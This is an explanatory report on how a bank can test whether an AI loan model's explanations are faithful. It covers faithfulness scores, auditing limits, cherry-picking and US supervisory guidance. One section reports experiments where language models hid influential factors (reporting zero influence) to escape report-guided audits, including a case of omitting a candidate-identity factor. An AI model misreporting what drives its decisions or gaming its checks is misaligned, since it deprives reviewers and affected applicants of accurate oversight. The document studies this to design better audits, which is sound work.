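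The study used four tasks. Fact-checking works as in the Paris example. In the analogy task, a model can complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to..." either because both cities are capitals or because each is a city in its country. In object counting, the edits change which objects belong to a category but leave the total the same. The list "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" contains two fruits, and still does if the countertop becomes a fruit and the grape becomes furniture. The fourth task needs several steps of reasoning, such as comparing how many children Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar had.

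Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores. Counterfactual edits and simulatability apply to explanations written after the answer. Four others alter a chain of thought by cutting it short (Early Answering), replacing it with dots (Filler Tokens), inserting an error (Adding Mistakes) or rewording it (Paraphrasing). CC-SHAP works on both kinds of explanation. It compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer with their values for the explanation. Each cell in the table gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B.

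| Score | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
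| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

All seven scores often failed to beat the random baseline of 0.5. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, above 0.5 in all eight results and significantly so in five. CC-SHAP reached 0.939 on analogies with Gemma but only 0.318 with Qwen. Filler Tokens was right on 82 per cent of the fact-checking pairs with Qwen and 28 per cent with Gemma, so a reviewer who validated it on one model and used it on the other would usually be misled. On multi-step reasoning, no score was significantly better than guessing, but with only 200 examples the test could easily have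 missed a score whose true value was 0.55.

Paraphrasing did not consistently improve with model size. In versions of Qwen with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, its score rose from 0.741 to 0.847 and then 0.936 on counting, but fell from 0.711 to 0.582 and then 0.396 on analogies.

These figures come from an early version of the paper, in which Filler Tokens averages 0.49, behind CC-SHAP on chains of thought (0.56) and Paraphrasing (0.55). In the version published in November 2025, Zaman and Srivastava conclude that performance varies with the task and model, and that Filler Tokens does best overall. The best-performing score changed between two versions of one study, so a reviewer should not approve a score just because it once came first.

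The near-zero rows are again yes-or-no scores, where ties are common. A score that ties on 98 per cent of pairs and splits the rest evenly gets 0.01, although counting each tie as half a success would give it 0.5. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared two forms of each of the four scores based on damaging the chain of thought. The yes-or-no form records only whether the answer changed, and the continuous form measures how far its probability moved. The continuous form always did better. With Qwen on fact-checking, Filler Tokens rose from 0.008 to 0.824. In the published version, they add that continuous scores can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

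### Whether the edits worked

All these results assume that the edit changed the model's reasoning and that the supplied explanation is faithful to the new reasoning. Suppose the bank tells one copy of the vendor's model to refer any firm with missed payments, and another to refer any firm that has flooded. Both refer the baker, but the second copy may still be reacting to the missed payments, as the original did. If so, the flooding explanation would be wrongly labelled as the faithful one for that copy.

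Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The explanation that fits a model's edit should have lower perplexity under that model than the other explanation. This was true of nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half the analogy pairs, perhaps because the edits contradict well-known facts. CC-SHAP scored 0.898 and 0.939 on analogy. If most of the analogy labels are reversed, those scores would mean that CC-SHAP favors the unfaithful explanation.

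Perplexity is a weak check, since a sentence that repeats a fact from the prompt will seem unsurprising even if the model ignored that fact when it answered. Fact-checking provides better evidence, because a successful edit should change a "Yes" about Paris to a "No". The counting edits leave the answer at two, so a model that ignored them would give the same answer as one that used them. Asking the edited model to count the fruits in "countertop" and "kiwifruit" would show the difference, because the edit changes that total.

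Another check edited the model with MEMIT, which changes its weights, instead of putting facts in the prompt. The paper reports that the two editing techniques agree strongly, with correlations across scores of 0.91 on fact-checking, 0.90 on analogies and 0.96 on counting. Most of that agreement comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which stay near zero with both techniques. Without those two scores, the correlations calculated from the published tables are −0.37 on fact-checking, 0.89 on analogies and 0.15 on counting. The correlation stays high only on analogies, where the prompt edits worked least well. Filler Tokens, the best score for Qwen on fact-checking, drops from 0.824 with prompt edits to 0.459 with MEMIT.

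The researchers also let Qwen write its own explanations. On analogies and counting, these often did not mention the edited fact. The model may have reasoned from the edit without mentioning it, or it may never have used the edit. The experiment can't distinguish the two. The low diagnosticity figures are therefore not conclusive evidence against the scores, but they also give a vendor no evidence that its chosen score works.

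### Disagreement in recent studies

The same behaviour can get different faithfulness scores depending on the scorer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) checked whether a reasoning model's chain of thought acknowledged a hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. A list of 38 text patterns classed 74.4 per cent of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that matched no pattern raised this to 82.6 per cent, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classed 69.7 per cent as faithful.

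When the two disagreed, it was mostly because the panel version accepted an explanation that Claude rejected. With the hint meant to exploit a tendency to agree with the user, this happened 883 times, and the reverse happened only twice. Young attributes this to different standards, since the text patterns match mentions of the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. An explanation that lists the applicant's town among the facts would pass the first standard, but could fail the second if it never connects the town with the referral. The choice between them also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the panel version and seventh under Claude.

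Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention an influence on the model's answer does not by itself prove an explanation unfaithful. They recommend adding other tests, including scores computed by damaging the chain of thought, although several of these scores were often no better than guessing in the early version of their study.

Disagreement between faithfulness scores also matters when developers use a score to choose explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such scores to pick self-explanations for use as worked examples in prompts. The scores often disagreed, so the choice of score affected which explanations were selected and how much they helped the model.

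Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do well on one score at a time. Among the four scores based on damaging the reasoning, training on one raised another in 96 of 144 comparisons, so they have something in common. But training for Adding Mistakes lowered Paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model does well on Adding Mistakes if its answer changes when its reasoning changes, and on Paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. A good explanation should pass both tests, but training for the first can make a model too sensitive to wording to do well on the second.

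### When the vendor picks the score

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that developers can adjust an evaluation's settings until it gives the result they want, or tune explanations to one score without making them more faithful. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how often either happens, but the experiments above show that both are possible.

Young's figures show how much a result can depend on the choice of classifier. Suppose a bank requires 80 per cent of explanations to acknowledge an influential hint, and each vendor may choose among the three classifiers after seeing the results. Eight of the twelve models could then claim a pass, but only one, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, reaches 80 per cent under all three. All eight vendors would be reporting a real measurement, and a reviewer who saw one figure from each could not tell which seven had depended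 on the choice of classifier.

When Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for the Adding Mistakes test, its score on that test nearly doubled, from 0.097 to 0.191. Filler Tokens rose slightly (0.155 to 0.163), Early Answering hardly changed (0.121 to 0.119), and Paraphrasing, which should be near zero, went from −0.022 to −0.038. A vendor who published only the Adding Mistakes scores could advertise twice the faithfulness. The actual gain is much narrower, though it may still have value, since the researchers found that improvements often came from reasoning that agreed better with the final answer.

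A vendor can have a good reason to prefer one score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things, and a bank that wants to know what happens when a phrase is removed should use comprehensiveness. The vendor can give that reason before anyone runs the test. If the vendor gives it only afterwards, the reviewer faces the same problem as with a vendor who tries ten versions of a highlight and reports the best. Knowing the diagnosticity of the published score would not solve this problem, because diagnosticity describes a score chosen in advance, not the most favorable of several.

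## Checking explanations with limited access and budget

Most of the tests so far need either many runs of the model on texts that the reviewer chooses or access to the model's internals. A vendor protecting its trade secrets may refuse both and hand over only a file of past applications, each with its recommendation and explanation. A reviewer who can run the model may still have the budget for only a few checks per application.

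### Explanations that cover very few cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out what an auditor can learn from such a file. They treat an explanation of the decision on application $x$ as a simple rule $g_x$ plus a region $R_x$ of similar applications in which the rule should match the model. Anchors gives the region explicitly, as limits within which applications get the same decision. LIME and gradient methods also fit this definition because they give a linear rule that holds near $x$, but they leave the region implicit. Shapley values don't fit, because it is unclear which region or rule they describe.

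If $f$ now stands for the model's decision, the local loss is the share of applications in the region for which the rule gets that decision wrong:

$$L(x) = P\big(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big)$$

The auditor sets a limit for this loss, say 10 per cent, and estimates the share of explanations that reach or exceed it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average loss, which could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

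To check the baker's explanation, the auditor needs other applications from the same region. If the region covers one application in 10,000, a file of 200 will contain 0.02 of them on average, and the auditor would need about 100,000 applications to expect ten. Combining evidence from many regions doesn't always help, because for some models a few applications from each region provide no evidence about whether the explanations are faithful.

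The lower bound makes this precise. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of applications that any region covers, and $\varepsilon$ the error the auditor will tolerate. For every auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations that make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of applications exceeds

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

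where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\varepsilon$ this grows almost as fast as $1/\lambda$, so halving the regions nearly doubles the data required. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that succeeds with an amount of data that grows as $1/\lambda$.

The region where an explanation applies can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs $d$ grows. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose a linear rule explains a point on the outer sphere and applies within a ball around that point. The rule either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is one case in 59,049 with 11 inputs and one in 3.5 billion with 21. The example is artificial, and the paper argues, without measuring them, that regions are tiny in practice,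 so the figures don't carry over to loan applications.

The bound applies to an auditor who cannot choose which applications to examine. However small the region is, a reviewer who can submit new texts could write a few hundred realistic variants of the baker's application that stay inside it and count how often the rule fails. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is to give an independent auditor fuller access, but they don't specify exactly what access that auditor would need. They also warn that a rule can match the model closely and still mislead people in other ways.

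How much access helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to audit small classifiers with five inputs. In one task, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input. Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Adding the classifier's raw score and then its internal activity improved detection. Another task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A bank that wants to compare referral rates between towns should therefore ask for more queries. If it suspects that the recommendations in the file belong to other applications, it should ask to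 see more than the recommendations.

### Explanations that save queries

Some explanations reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's town. The auditor knows the type of model, chooses the queries, and receives a true decision and a true explanation for each one. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the town until a pair gets different decisions. If one in 100 such pairs gets different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

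For a linear classifier, a single query is enough if the explanation is a counterfactual, which here means the nearest input that gets the other decision. Suppose the model refers an application when $2a - c + 0t$ exceeds some threshold, where $a$ is the arrears, $c$ the cash reserves and $t$ a number that stands for the town. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the counterfactual $x'$ satisfies

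$$x' - x = s\,(2, -1, 0)$$

for some number $s$. The town stays the same because its weight is zero. If it had any weight, the nearest counterfactual would change it.

A true anchor can be useless to an auditor. In the worst case, it covers only inputs that the auditor already knew would get the same decision, and the number of queries grows with the number of inputs, much as it does without explanations. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half the queries to reach a lower error on census income data. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path that led to the decision. The auditor may have to explore the whole tree, but for a tree of 1,030 nodes on a credit default dataset, the audit took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

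These savings depend on a simple model and an honest supplier. If the supplier answers all the queries from another model, the auditor can't detect it, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations are in doubt, checking them can take more model runs than auditing without them. Suppose the supplier says that 98 per cent of inputs within an anchor get the same decision. By the bound in *XAudit*, the auditor would need about 18,400 samples to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the 299 random pairs, which requires no explanations, takes only 598 runs.

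### When silence pays

A reviewer who can run the model still has to decide what to check. Suppose the vendor's model gives each factor in an application an influence score from 0 to 1, and the reviewer has the budget to check one factor per application. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on the factors with high scores, which seems efficient, can reward a model for leaving factors out.

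They define the true influence $\Delta_j$ of factor $j$ as the probability that replacing it changes the model's answer. The verifier makes $n$ replacements and records the share $\hat D_j$ that change the answer. The Counterfactual Brier Score then penalises the squared error of each reported score $p_j$, summed over the factors checked:

$$\text{CBS} = -\sum_j (p_j - \hat D_j)^2$$

The expected penalty for checking one factor is

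$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The first term is zero for a truthful report. The second is measurement noise, which is present whenever the verifier checks a factor. If the verifier chooses factors independently of the report, this noise is the same whatever the model reports, so a truthful report has the best expected score.

Suppose changing the town changes the answer half the time, and each check consists of three trials. The result can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a truthful report of 0.5 always incurs some loss. The average loss is $0.5 \times 0.5/3$, or 0.083 per check. A report of zero would incur an average loss of 0.333 if the verifier checked it. But a verifier that chooses factors in proportion to their reported scores never checks a factor with a score of zero, so that report incurs no loss.

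The remedy is to choose some factors without looking at the report. Suppose the application also mentions arrears, which always change the answer and which the model truthfully scores at 1. The verifier makes one check per application. It picks one of the two factors at random in a fixed share of applications, and follows the reported scores in the rest. These are the expected losses:

| Share of checks that ignore the report | Town reported as 0.5 | Town reported as 0 |
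|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 25% | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| All | 0.042 | 0.167 |

In the first two rows, a report that omits the town does better than a truthful one, but the truthful report does better once the share exceeds about 18 per cent. If every factor changes the answer half the time, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 25 per cent, above which a truthful report does better than a report of all zeros. In their experiments, 10 per cent was enough in almost all cases, perhaps because many factors always or never changed the answer and so produced no noise. A reviewer with noisier factors needs a larger share or more trials per check. Using nine trials instead of three would lower the threshold from 25 per cent to 10 per cent.

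Their proof compares truthful reporting only with reporting nothing. As long as the report guides some of the checks, the model can still gain by slightly understating an influence. In the 25 per cent row, it would do best by giving the town a score of about 0.46, which would hardly mislead anyone. A bonus for every reported factor that the verifier checks would reward overstatement instead. Giving a score of $p$ to a factor with no influence loses only $p^2$ when the factor is checked, so with a bonus of $B$ the model gains from any false score below $\sqrt{B}$.

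### What the models did

Zhang and colleagues first tested a synthetic agent, a program that calculates the report with the best expected score, using influence estimates from 4,000 cases. When the checks followed the report, the agent reported zero influence for 36.9 per cent of factors, although they had some, and reported the other 63.1 per cent truthfully. Those others probably had no influence, since adding a bonus made the agent inflate exactly 63.1 per cent of factors. This would mean it had concealed every factor that had influence. With fully independent checks, it reported every factor truthfully. When 10 per cent of the checks were independent, it reported about 98 per cent truthfully. Two other scoring rules gave the same pattern.

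They then tested five language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on questions about social bias, arithmetic, reading and common sense. Each model saw a description of how the verifier would choose its checks, a menu of possible reports and an instruction to maximise its reward. In one version, the menu also listed the expected reward for each report and told the model to pick the highest. The models then almost always chose silence under report-driven checks and truth under independent ones, but this required little more than finding the largest number in a list.

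Without the listed rewards, the models adapted much less, although the prompt for report-driven checks stated that factors rated zero would almost never be checked. In games over several rounds, with feedback on their scores, they suppressed more factors under report-driven checks. Zhang and colleagues treat this result only as evidence of the direction of the effect. The experiments therefore don't show that current models would work out for themselves that not reporting a factor is to their advantage.

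Checks guided by a model's reported scores can miss a factor even if the model has no strategy for evading them. In one question, Helen did badly on the mathematics part of an interview and John did well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say who was good at mathematics. It chose John and reported a score of zero for the candidates' identity, although changing their identity changed its answer. A verifier who followed the reported scores would not have checked identity.

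### The reviewer selects the cases

Whoever supplies an explanation can often make it look benign. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an auditor could detect selective explanations. One decision usually has several valid counterfactuals, so a supplier can state one rule for choosing among them and follow another. In the paper's example, the supplier's stated rule was to change as few features as possible, but it also avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status.

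The auditor had the code, the random seeds and the stated rule, but found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases has a 43 per cent chance ($0.92^{10}$) of containing none. According to Hinns and colleagues, an auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of finding discrepancies in practice. Even an auditor who reproduces every reported explanation can't tell which other runs the supplier tried and left out.

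The reviewer, not the vendor, should select the cases after the vendor has fixed the model, the explanation software and its settings. If 10 per cent of the vendor's highlights are unfaithful, a random sample of 30 cases has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the vendor chooses the cases after seeing the results, even 3,000 may include none.

A random sample can miss a rare fault, so part of the budget should go to applications that the reviewer writes to test a particular suspicion, such as the baker's text with a different town. Within each application, the checks that ignore the report don't have to treat all factors equally either. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to factors known to be critical. For example, the bank could check the town in every sampled application, whether or not the vendor's software shades it.

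## What a bank's model reviewer can accept as evidence

The main guidance on model risk for US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has no rule on how to test a highlight. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Banks know it as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011.

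### What US supervisors ask for

The agencies kept effective challenge as part of sound practice. For the loan model, this requires a reviewer who can run a deletion test or find the flaw in one that someone else ran, who sets the thresholds instead of accepting the vendor's, and who can have the highlight switched off if it fails the test.

Explanations fall under conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines a model's design and assumptions. The agencies write that evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore offer a highlight as evidence. The agencies don't explain how to tell a good interpretability measure from a bad one, but they ask for critical analysis of the quality of the developers' evidence. A highlight that nobody could have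 shown to be wrong would do badly in such an analysis.

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, so a reviewer who insists on a planted-cause test is applying the bank's own standard rather than a federal one. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

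A footnote also excludes generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence), because both are new and changing quickly. The principles still apply to other AI models. The agencies define a model as a method that processes data into quantitative estimates. The vendor's product fits that definition if it is a classifier that turns a text into a score, like the BERT models in the earlier experiments. If a second language model then writes a paragraph giving the reasons for the referral, that part is out of scope.

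The harder case is a general-purpose chat model that the vendor has instructed to answer only "approve" or "refer". This is a generative model used as a classifier, and the footnote doesn't say whether the exclusion depends on the technology or its use. The reviewer should record which reading the bank has adopted. The choice matters less because the agencies also say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover.

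### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026, Bulletin 2026-54), published on 4 November 2026, announces a framework for bank examiners that does cover generative models. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary systems too. The uses covered include credit decisions. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April principles already apply to the others. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow.

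This framework isn't a set of rules for banks either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that most of the framework's language is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

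It still indicates what an examiner might ask about the loan model. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests rating each use of AI on several factors, including whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that meets legal duties such as giving reasons for a credit denial. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The loan model could belong in either, depending on whether a person looks at the applications it approves.

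According to a summary of the framework in the National Law Review, conventional validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary from run to run or whose vendors often change them. The OCC also encourages banks to consider whether they have the right to test a vendor's system and whether the vendor must warn them of material changes. Without those rights, a reviewer can't run most of the tests in the earlier sections or tell whether last year's results still apply to the current model.

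More guidance may follow. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The FDIC's request for comments on technology examinations, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, is separate.

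### Reasons for turning an applicant down

US lenders also have to give reasons when they deny credit. The compliance blog RiskTemplate reports in *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026) that a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still requires specific and accurate reasons, however complex the model. A blog is a weak source for a legal duty, so the bank's lawyers should confirm it against the Bureau's current rules. As the blog describes it, the duty does not require any particular test of an explanation method.

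A highlight can still end up in a denial letter. Suppose an underwriter sees "missed payments" highlighted, agrees with the referral and turns the baker down, citing missed payments. If the model had reacted to the baker's town instead, and the underwriter would otherwise have approved the loan, the letter gives the reason suggested by the highlight and omits the town, which led to the referral.

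The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. A system that assesses loans to companies, such as an incorporated bakery, may fall outside that category. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has five principles for how banks manage model risk, including independent validation. A duty to explain a decision or validate a model does not by itself require a bank to test whether an explanation is faithful.

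### A generated reason that contradicted its scores

If a language model writes the reasons, a bank can at least check them against the attributions they are meant to express. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) does this for a system trained and tested on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications. One model predicts default, and software averages SHAP and LIME scores for each input. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, then writes two or three sentences from a prompt that lists the four highest-scoring factors and how each one affected the risk.

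Pratama and Tseng then applied three checks, which software could run automatically:

- **Membership:** every factor in the text is among those the prompt supplied as drivers.
- **Direction:** the text and the attribution agree on whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the factor with the highest score.

In one reported case, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the model gave a 94 per cent probability of default. The generated text listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan for a venture as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, renting did raise the predicted risk, but age, income and the venture lowered it, with scores of −0.009, −0.057 and −0.072. Age was not among the four factors supplied. The text also omitted the size of the loan, which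 had by far the highest score, at 0.33. It therefore failed all three checks, although it read well and correctly described the risk as high.

Pratama and Tseng caution that one audited failure does not establish a failure rate. The case was a worked example distributed with their code, not a random draw, so it can't support even a rough estimate. The failure does refute the claim in an earlier draft of their paper that the narratives accurately reflect the attributions. They recommend checking every text after the model writes it, and using a fixed template whenever a check fails.

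Passing all three checks would show only that the text agreed with the attributions, and the attributions may be wrong about the model. In this study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but often ordered them differently, and the input ranked first by LIME was eleventh under SHAP. A text could match the average of the two perfectly without describing what drove the prediction. To find out whether this applicant's income raised or lowered the predicted risk, someone would have to change the income and run the model again. They would also have to decide whether to change the loan-to-income ratio, which is a separate input.

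An explanation that is faithful to the model can still be a poor basis for a denial letter. A record of past default ranked sixteenth of the 17 inputs by SHAP score, while the lender's own loan grade ranked second. Pratama and Tseng explain that the grade already reflects credit history. A letter based on the highest scores would therefore leave out past defaults, even though they influenced the decision through the grade.

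### Writing the plan before the test

Suppose the bank wants to use the vendor's highlight in two ways. It would show the highlight to underwriters next to each referred application, and cite it in the compliance file as evidence that the model doesn't refer people because of a place name or non-native English. The second use needs much stronger evidence, because the bank would be relying on the highlight to reveal a fault if there is one.

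Before anyone runs a test, the reviewer records the versions of the model and the software, the attribution method and its baseline, and the applications the claims cover, here English texts of 20 to 150 words. The reviewer also writes down each claim, the result that would support it and the result that would refute it:

| Claim | Test | Pass | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three cited words matter more than random ones in at least 80% of applications | Delete each set from 200 applications and compare the drops | Cited words win in 170 or more | Cited words win in 149 or fewer |
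| The highlight shades arrears because of what the model learned about referral | Run the software on 20 models trained on shuffled labels | None shades arrears as often as the real model does | No refuting result; a match leaves the claim unsupported |
| The software misses fewer than 5% of place names that cause referrals | 60 copies of the model, each with a different planted name | No misses | 7 or more misses |
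| It flags a harmless place name in fewer than 10% of models | 60 clean copies | At most 1 flag | 11 or more flags |
| It misses fewer than 15% of models that penalise non-native English | 20 copies trained to refer texts with typical second-language errors | No misses | 7 or more misses |

In the deletion test, the random words match the cited ones by part of speech, so that broken grammar doesn't decide the result. Highlights chosen without regard to the model would win about 100 of the 200 comparisons.

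The table deliberately leaves a gap between its last two columns for results that neither establish the claim nor refute it. If the cited words win in 160 of the 200 applications, the observed share is exactly 80 per cent, but the true share could easily be 75 or 85. The thresholds limit both mistaken passes and mistaken refutations. If the true rate were exactly the claimed one, the claim would pass less than 5 per cent of the time and be refuted less than 5 per cent of the time.

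Before running the highlighting software, the reviewer confirms that each planted name causes referrals and that the matching clean copy ignores it. If the vendor had to train 63 copies to get 60 in which the planting worked, the three failures go into the log with the reason for excluding them. If the reviewer allowed exclusions after seeing the highlights, the vendor could describe every miss as a failed planting.

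The plan also states what the bank will do if the highlight fails a test. If it fails the deletion test, the bank switches it off for underwriters. If it fails a planted-cause test, the bank stops citing it as evidence about that kind of cause, and the reviewer tests for the cause directly. The bank and the vendor should agree on these consequences before testing, because otherwise a failure tends to lead to a discussion about whether the test was fair, when the vendor already has a reason to defend its product.

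### The results

Suppose that in 174 of the 200 deletion comparisons, deleting the cited words changes the model's output more than deleting other words does. Suppose also that the software highlights "arrears" less often for each of the 20 models trained on shuffled labels than for the real model. It finds all 60 planted place names and wrongly flags one of the 60 clean copies. But it misses 17 of the 20 copies that penalise non-native English, because the cause is spread over articles, verb endings and word order, so no single word gets a high score.

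The highlight can stay on the underwriters' screens. The bank can cite it, within limits, as evidence about place names, but not about language. The reviewer therefore corrects the English in 200 real applications without changing the facts, and counts how many recommendations change. In the guidance, the agencies suggest limiting a model's use when a bank needs it before validation is complete. Until the language test is finished, the bank could have underwriters decide applications in non-native English without seeing the model's recommendation.

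The vendor may respond by changing the software, perhaps by adding up scores over whole sentences, which could improve it. The new version must still pass the whole plan on new applications and newly trained copies, since the vendor has seen the old ones. The first failure stays in the log, so a later reader can see that the version that passed was the second attempt.

### No misses in 60 cases

Finding all 60 planted names does not mean that the software never misses one. If its true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

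$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 60$ this comes to 4.9 per cent, so the reviewer can report with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses at most about one planted name in 20. One miss would have raised the limit to 7.7 per cent, and two misses to 10.1 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299 cases without a miss, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a vendor who claims near-perfect detection after a few dozen trials.

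The cases have to be independent. If 60 applications that mention Alderford are run through one altered copy of the model and the software finds the name in the first, it will probably find it in the others, so the 60 could be worth as little as one case. Six copies with ten applications each could be worth as little as six cases, and no misses in six is compatible with a miss rate of 39 per cent. A vendor who reports only the number of applications has left out the most important figure, the number of copies.

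The limit also applies only to causes like the planted ones, so it doesn't cover subtler uses of place names, such as a use that occurs only in combination with certain trades.

### Pass, fail and untested

The validation report should keep the result of a test separate from conclusions about the model:

| Result | The reviewer may write | The reviewer may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, place names | "The software found all 60 planted names and flagged 1 of 60 clean copies. It flags no place name in our model. This is evidence against reliance on a single name." | "The model does not use location." |
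| Fail, non-native English | "The software missed 17 of 20 planted cases. The bank should not rely on it to detect this problem." | "The model penalises non-native English." |
| Untested, texts over 150 words | "Nobody has tested the highlight on long applications. We don't know whether it is faithful there." | "We found no problems with long applications." |

The fail is the easiest of the three to misread. It shows that the software can't be trusted to find a certain fault, but not whether the vendor's model has that fault. Correcting the English in 200 applications tests whether the model has it, and the result could well favour the vendor.

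"Untested" and "failed" mean different things. An untested highlight may be faithful, and a developer can keep using it for ideas about what to check. But a reviewer can't accept it as evidence for the compliance file, however sensible the shading looks. The same applies to a result between the two thresholds, although the report should give the numbers, because the next reviewer can learn more from 165 wins out of 200 than from no test.

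Each statement also applies to only one version of the product. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the law firm Steptoe notes the OCC's view that validating a system at a single point in time may be insufficient when a vendor's updates or a new prompt can change its behaviour. After an update, the bank could immediately repeat the deletion test on a fresh sample, since it takes little effort, and record the planted-cause results as untested on the new version until someone repeats those tests too.

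### Whether the cost is worth it

The plan above is expensive. The deletion comparison takes about 600 runs of the model, plus the computation for the highlights. The controls require training 160 more models, not counting failed plantings. A bank that makes a few dozen small-business loans a month could spend more on testing the highlights than it earns from the loans.

In their guidance, the agencies expect the rigour of validation to match a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it and monitor its performance. Proportionality therefore justifies leaving tests out, but not reporting an untested highlight as though it had passed, since labelling it "untested" takes no extra work.

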